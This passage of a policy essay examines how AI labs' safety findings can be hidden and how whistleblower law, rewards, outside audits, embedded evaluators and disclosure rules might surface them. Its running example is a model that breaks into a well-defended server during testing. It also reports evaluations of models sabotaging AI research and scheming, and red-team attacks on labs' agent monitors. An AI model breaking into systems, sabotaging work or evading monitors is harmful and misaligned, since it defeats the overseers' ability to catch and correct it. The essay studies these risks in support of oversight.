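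The American bill would cover her even if nobody had broken the law, but only if the lab had failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues say no federal whistleblower law has used this wording before and that courts would take years to settle what it means. Until then, an employer could point to any response, however superficial. The tester's lab could say it had described the break-in in an appendix and planned to monitor the model after launch. To keep her protection, she would then have to prove that this wasn't enough, which she and her lead disagree about.

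Evaluators who work for outside testing organisations would have less protection. Gitau and colleagues point out that these evaluators may see a lab leave out results or set up a test that makes a model look weaker than it is. But their contract is with the testing organisation, so neither SB 53 nor the bill as drafted would clearly protect them. Gitau and colleagues suggest covering anyone to whom a lab gives access to an unreleased model under a written agreement.

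If the lab is a listed company such as Anthropic, the tester has another option. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. If she reasonably believes that the lab misled investors about the break-in, she can tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market. But her complaint would have to be about misleading investors rather than endangering the public, so she would need to explain why the break-in matters to the share price.

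She might find it hard to work all of this out by Friday. Beri and Baker found that whistleblowers were often under great stress, which seemed to affect their decisions, and they recommend a government body to advise people before they report. The office that receives her report also needs staff who can read the log, because a lawyer who doesn't know how unusual the break-in is could easily accept the lab's explanation.

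### The case for paying whistleblowers

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects as a result of their tips, and the regulator of US commodity and derivatives markets does the same. From 2010 to 2023, the SEC's programme brought in more than $4 billion in penalties. That total doesn't show how much the SEC would have found without paying whistleblowers, but it is large enough to suggest that the programme is useful.

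The simplest argument for paying whistleblowers is that honesty can cost them a lot of money. Sayidali and colleagues note that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign the company's exit agreement. Laws against retaliation are meant to restore what a whistleblower has lost, but she may wait years for the money, and no court can make former colleagues want to work with her again.

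Rewards also seem to encourage reporting. Beri and Baker cite a review of experiments which found that people are more likely to report wrongdoing if they can earn money from it. Money was part of the motive in at least 27% of their own cases, although only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them. They also cite economic theory that rewards should be larger when the offender gains more from breaking the law and the whistleblower loses more by reporting it. They expect both the gains and the losses to be large in AI, so they suggest paying whistleblowers a larger share of the penalties than the SEC does, unless the penalties are already very large.

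SB 53 offers whistleblowers no share of its penalties, and any share would be small. With a maximum fine of $1 million, a 30% share would be at most $300,000. In the earlier example, the tester needed $60,000 to make an honest report worthwhile. If she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the state will win its case and collect the full fine, the reward would be worth $30,000 to her on average, half of what she needs. The chance would have to be one in five, or higher if she also considers the risk of losing her job.

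Gitau and colleagues propose fining companies up to 1% of their worldwide revenue for retaliating against a whistleblower. If a lab with revenue of $50 billion were fined 1% for hiding a dangerous result, it would pay $500 million. A tenth of that, $50 million, would be enough of a reward to tempt even an employee with a lot of shares to report.

But a scheme modelled on the SEC's would pay the tester a share of any penalty, so she would get nothing if the softened break-in turned out to be legal, however useful her warning was. Such a scheme would mainly encourage reports of broken rules. To reward warnings about dangers that break no rules, the government would have to pay from its own funds and decide how much each warning was worth.

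### False reports, trust and secrets

Large rewards will also attract people with nothing useful to say. The SEC received about 24,980 tips, complaints and referrals in its 2024 financial year and paid 47 whistleblowers, though most of those payments will have been for older tips. Critics say that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sort through these submissions, which would mean at least 500 each.

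Beri and Baker argue that false reports do little harm unless a regulator believes them. Suppose a lab that hides results has a 40% chance of being fined and an honest lab has a 5% chance. Honesty then lowers the risk by 35 percentage points. If false reports raised the honest lab's chance to 25%, honesty would lower the risk by only 15 points, and the lab would have less reason to be honest. A regulator could guard against this by paying only for evidence that someone else can check, such as the tester's log.

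Some people worry that financial rewards drive out better motives, so that employees who would have reported out of conscience hold back for fear of looking greedy. Beri and Baker say the experimental evidence on this is conflicting. They also cite a study of 26 drug-industry whistleblowers who could claim 15% to 25% of whatever the government recovered. These whistleblowers named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons. Their answers may be self-flattering, but they give no sign that the money had displaced their principles.

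There is less evidence on whether rewards damage trust between colleagues, but the worry is reasonable. Testers depend on developers to tell them what a model can do and where its safeguards are weak. Developers may stop writing down their doubts if each one could earn a colleague millions of dollars. OpenAI defended the October dismissals partly by citing the need for "a high degree of trust", and a lab without any trust would struggle to find dangers. But rewards are meant to disrupt the kind of trust that lets team members rely on each other to keep quiet about a break-in.

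A reward could also encourage a tester to delay her report. If it is a percentage of the fine, and the fine grows with the harm, she would earn more by reporting the break-in after the launch than before it. Regulators could reduce this temptation by paying more for early warnings. They could also refuse to pay anyone who had delayed reporting evidence.

Beri and Baker suggest that auditors and others who already have strong reasons to report wrongdoing may not need the same rewards. The SEC generally doesn't pay internal auditors and compliance staff for what they learn in their jobs, but it makes exceptions, such as when they have reported a problem inside the company and waited 120 days. A safety tester's job is also to find problems, so a similar rule might deny a reward to the person who knows most about the break-in. The 120-day wait is also longer than the typical gap between major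 AI model releases. Since testers don't normally earn anything for an unwelcome finding, there is a good case for treating them more generously than auditors.

The remaining objection is that a whistleblower may give away secrets. Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes Christopher Wylie, who revealed how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook users' data. He risked legal action for breaking his confidentiality agreements, but his disclosure led to several federal inquiries, and the public benefited from knowing. Publishing a method for breaking into well-defended servers is different, because it could cause the harm the tester wants to prevent.

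All four people in Beri and Baker's sample who sought anonymity gave their information to journalists or WikiLeaks. We can't tell whether a reward would have led any of them to an official channel instead, and some of their complaints were about the government itself. But a reward that only a regulator can pay gives people a reason to go to the regulator first. The regulator would then have to keep the material safe, which is a serious task if lab employees start sending it working cyberattacks. In many cases, the tester could avoid sending the method by telling the regulator which model she tested, on what date and against which software. The regulator could then demand the log from the lab.

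## What can outside reviewers add?

A reviewer from outside the lab could find the softened break-in even if the tester never reports it. Ideally, the outsider owns no shares in the lab, has no friends on the development team and doesn't want a job there. But outsiders can find only what their task and access allow, and labs still mostly control both.

### Three different jobs

Outsiders can test an AI model themselves, check whether the lab followed its own safety framework, or check the evidence behind the internal reviewers' conclusions.

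Testing the model is an established practice. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the group's tests of new models for deception and sabotage. In February 2026, Apollo reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex was better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research, with near-perfect scores on those tasks. On the same day, it published an entry for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saying it had declined to give any formal assessment. Readers can learn from that entry that Apollo hadn't cleared the model, but not whether it was dangerous.

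*Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that some early tests of GPT-4 and Claude by the group that became METR were not audits. It explains that the testers had signed non-disclosure agreements, lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the labs what they found.

METR has since begun to check internal reviewers' evidence. For its review of Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, METR (2025) read the unredacted report and a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and interviewed key employees. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR drew on another internal critique, five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions. This access lets METR notice if Anthropic's own critics raised a problem that the published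 report leaves out, but it can't reveal a problem that the critics never heard about.

The table shows how each job could help with the four ways for a danger to get through a review.

| What went wrong | Testing the model | Checking compliance | Checking the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody looked for the danger | Can catch it, if outsiders choose their own tests | Can catch it if the framework required the test | May notice a gap in the test plan |
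| People looked and missed it | Can catch it with a better test | Seldom | Can spot a weak test |
| Someone found it and didn't report it | Only by finding it again | Perhaps, through interviews | Can catch it if the log survives |
| An executive went ahead anyway | No | Only if the framework forbade it | Can show what the executive knew |

Under Anthropic's current policy, the two decision-makers can sometimes accept a serious finding and still go ahead. A compliance reviewer would then correctly report that they had followed the rules.

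### The 2025 proposal for compliance reviews

In May 2025, Homewood and colleagues described how a lab could hire outsiders to check whether it follows its safety framework. Anthropic and G42 had already promised to commission such reviews. Many promises in these frameworks are vague, so the researchers suggest turning them into specific steps that a reviewer can mark as done or not done, and then checking a random sample. For example, a lab might require a second person to repeat every successful attack before the launch decision, and a reviewer could then see if nobody had done so.

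No type of firm has all the necessary skills. The four biggest accounting firms know how to check compliance and protect secrets but know little about advanced AI. Groups such as METR understand the models but had never done a compliance review. Homewood and colleagues suggest that an accounting firm could hire AI specialists as subcontractors, although sharing the work can make it unclear who is responsible for the result.

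They describe three levels of ambition. The last row of the table applies them to the overnight break-in.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A big accounting firm | The firm and an AI evaluation group | The firm and several kinds of specialist |
| What they see | Organisation charts, board minutes, public statements | Also written procedures and staff interviews | Also internal messages, test results and system logs |
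| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| What a breach leads to | No delay | Delay to some actions until the lab complies in a few key areas | The same, with more key areas |
| Would it find the softened break-in? | Almost certainly not | If somebody mentions it | Probably, if the log survives |

Homewood and colleagues think that leading labs could manage either of the first two levels in their first review. But a minimalist review might do harm, because the lab could announce that it had passed even if the break-in was described in an appendix that the reviewer never opened.

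The lab's board and managers would normally get a detailed report, and other employees could read a lightly redacted one. The reviewer could write the public summary, which would make it harder for the lab to publicize only the flattering parts. The lab would still have a good deal of control over what happens next. In versions of the review that delay a launch, it could decide which findings it agrees with before acting on them.

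The timing of reviews is also a problem. If staff know that reviewers come every January, they may follow the rules more carefully then. A review before each launch would check compliance when it matters most, but it could delay the launch, so labs are likely to resist it.

### Staff who censor themselves

All of this depends on what employees are willing to tell an outside reviewer. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may withhold or alter information, which could leave the reviewer with a tidy but misleading account of how the lab works.

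Some employees will fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, some will expect nothing to change, and some will worry that talking to an outsider breaks their confidentiality agreements. Employees also have a legal reason to keep quiet on the company's behalf, because a review showing that the lab knew about a possible harm and didn't respond properly could later serve as evidence of negligence in court.

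The pressure is especially strong when a launch rewards everyone. Homewood and colleagues cite a study which found that employees may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward, and note that a launch or a rise in the company's value could be such a reward. Suppose a launch pays ten people $50,000 each. If the tester tells a reviewer about the break-in, she risks $50,000 of her own money and $450,000 of her colleagues', and she knows they would be unhappy about it even if nobody threatens her.

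More intrusive reviews don't necessarily solve this. If reviewers read the lab's messages, staff may move sensitive conversations to places that leave no record. The log of the break-in would still exist, but there might be no evidence of why the team lead called it a one-off.

However, Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees may tell outside reviewers about problems they haven't reported to senior management. The tester might find it easier to talk to an outsider who has no say over her bonus.

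They recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews with a credible promise of anonymity, and strong protection for whistleblowers. Managers should also spell out what employees may tell reviewers and how far confidentiality agreements apply. This takes little effort, and it would help employees who stay silent because they are unsure what they may say, while preventing others from using confidentiality as an excuse. Reviewers could also protect the tester by asking everyone on the team the same questions, so that a manager can't tell from the list of interviews who raised the problem.

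Another suggestion, to pay bonuses for compliance and penalise breaches, could backfire. If everyone gets a bonus when the reviewers find no breach, the whole team has another reason to hide a breach. As with development teams, it would be safer to penalise people for hiding a problem than for having one.

This openness can be fragile. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes his account and says it remains committed to working with independent safety organisations. Whether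 or not he is right, employees may become more cautious, because they can't check why the researchers were dismissed.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic has come closer than OpenAI to doing so. On 15 October, it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

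METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic being able to veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may publicly disagree with them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both labs were seeking significant control over what outsiders could publish, so Anthropic seems to have given up some of the control it wanted.

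Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This helps reduce self-censorship, since the tester wouldn't have to wonder whether she was allowed to mention the break-in. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks, but Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably ask it to leave, which a bank can't do with its inspectors.

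Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish its review. Anthropic plans a middle tier, in which evaluators would see more than SecureBio does and could publish without approval.

Anthropic also has a commercial evaluator, Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Evaluators are supposed to be independent, for instance by holding no shares in the lab and receiving no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. But Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, Tom's Guide reports, and the two companies already do business together. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties.

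### OpenAI's narrower version

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro, OpenAI promised them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The work is valuable. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training that rewards a model for success) and can decide what to prioritise within that run. Apollo will send six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

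This still falls short of employee-level access. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, so its work looks more like consulting than auditing.

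OpenAI also limits whom the assessors can talk to. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose the staff Apollo can speak with and must approve the staff Transluce speaks with. According to Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a weak source relaying reporting by the American broadcaster NPR, assessors can ask to speak to others but must involve OpenAI's management first. OpenAI replied that the industry has no established standards for such work and that the company expects to deepen these relationships.

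Who chooses the interviewees can greatly affect what outside reviewers learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five people at a lab know about the softened result, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it in a private interview. If they decide independently, reviewers who interview all five have an 83% chance of hearing about it (1 − 0.7⁵). If the lab picks two of the five at random, the chance falls to 51%. If it picks the two most loyal, and each of them has only a 5% chance of mentioning it, the chance is about 10%.

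Even if the tester gets to speak to Apollo, Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This is a reasonable protection against rumours, but asking OpenAI to confirm that a team lead moved a break-in to an appendix would reveal that somebody has talked, and there may be only three people who could have done so. The tester would be much safer if Apollo could find the log without her.

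### The accord and the state laws

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the White House accord of September 2026 refers to "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR describes this as a pledge by the companies, whereas CNBC says President Trump "encouraged" them to find such a partner. OpenAI presents its four agreements as part of meeting the accord.

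| | Who chooses the reviewer | Who pays | Who reads the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR takes no fee | The public, apart from redactions |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with limited rights to publish so far |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR takes no fee | OpenAI, and the public in part |
| The accord's auditor | The company | The accord leaves this open | A committee of the company's board |

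No law requires the labs to continue any of these arrangements, so a lab that disliked a report could withdraw access or decline to renew the agreement. This gives the lab much of the power an employer has to fire someone, even over a reviewer it doesn't pay.

State law should remove part of that choice. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits starting in 2028, so a lab couldn't legally skip one because it was busy. But requiring an annual audit doesn't make the auditor independent. Gujarat's factories also had to be audited every year, and most of the false reports disappeared only after researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors. The Illinois audits could have the same problem. A federal law that overrode the state's rules could also end the audits before they start.

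California's public auditor registry can help a lab or a regulator find an auditor, and the threat of removal could discourage careless work. However, if labs can pick anyone on the list, auditors may still compete to be the most agreeable.

### Access, expertise and repeat business

Even an honest outsider needs help from insiders to know where to look. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that evaluators often get limited access to a model, little information about it and not much time. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

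Outsiders can occasionally find incidents without the lab's help. In August 2026, two researchers who were searching the open web for stray AI agents found two months of activity, apparently by OpenAI's agents, on a public wiki. OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks and hadn't announced it, according to TNW. Nobody could have found the tester's log by searching the web, because the break-in happened on the lab's own computers.

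With enough access, a small outside team can find things insiders have missed. METR's *Updates* describes two exercises in 2026, each three weeks long, in which outsiders attacked the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses.

Few people can do this work, though, and there is a lot of it. In their brief investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. METR has also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, tested new models from both labs before release, and taken on the embedded work. If METR tends to miss a certain kind of problem, several reviews that look separate will all tend to miss it. The Illinois audits will also need qualified people, and a registry won't increase the number available.

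Labs also have a fair reason to be selective about whom they let in. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a security review and later used it to steal data from the bank Capital One. METR had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes the attackers accessed nothing sensitive.

Repeat business creates the problem Tirole described, in which a long relationship makes it easier to exchange favours. Suppose an audit firm makes $2 million a year from a lab and expects to keep it as a client for five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, it costs the firm $3 million on average. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of causing a scandal that costs the firm $20 million, it costs only $1 million on average. Homewood and colleagues expect smaller auditors to feel this pressure more, because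 one big client may provide much of their income. They add that clients value a reputable auditor, so being too lenient can also hurt a firm's business.

METR avoids the problem of fees. Its *Featured Research* states that the group accepts no payment for this work, though labs supply access and the use of their models. METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But a group that studies the most advanced models needs access to them, so a lab can still pressure it by threatening to withdraw that access.

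### What withheld evidence prevents

Outsiders who never enter the lab have to rely on what it publishes. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most important claims about AI safety are often the hardest to check, which it calls an "evidential inversion". Researchers who claim that a model recognises images well usually publish the code and the test, so anyone can repeat the test. But a lab may publish only a few sentences of summary to support a claim that testers found its model gives no serious help with biological weapons.

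Without the details, a reader can't tell a careful test from a careless one. Suppose a lab announces that it tried to make its model break into a well-defended server and failed. If the model succeeds on 10% of attempts, a tester who tries three times will see no break-in 73% of the time, while one who tries 30 times will see none only 4% of the time. The announcement could be true after either test, so the reader needs to know how many attempts the lab made, which software the model attacked, what instructions and tools it had, and what the lab counted as success.

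Missing details hide collusion as well as honest mistakes. If a tester and a development team agree to stop after three attempts and don't report that number, readers can't distinguish their published result from that of a thorough search.

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows the current limits of openness. The company published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outside bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, published evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative disclosure to date. But key parts of the risk report were redacted, many of the tests relied on internal methods, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the safety claims.

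Some of this evidence, such as a full record of the overnight break-in, should stay secret. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose three levels of disclosure for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Researchers would publish the evidence if that is safe. If it isn't, they would show it to a confidential panel or approved auditors and publish a summary. If they can't show it even in confidence, they could still mention the result, but they couldn't use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or safe enough to release.

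The third rule would be the most useful at the tester's lab. The lab could keep the log private only if it stopped saying that its tests show the model is safe. To make that claim, it would have to let an outsider read the log, and the outsider would find the break-in unless someone had deleted the record of it.

A conference can enforce such a rule only by rejecting papers. It can't delay a launch, and a lab can announce its results on its own website instead. A regulator or a large customer could apply the same principle with more force by refusing to rely on any safety claim whose evidence no independent reviewer has seen.
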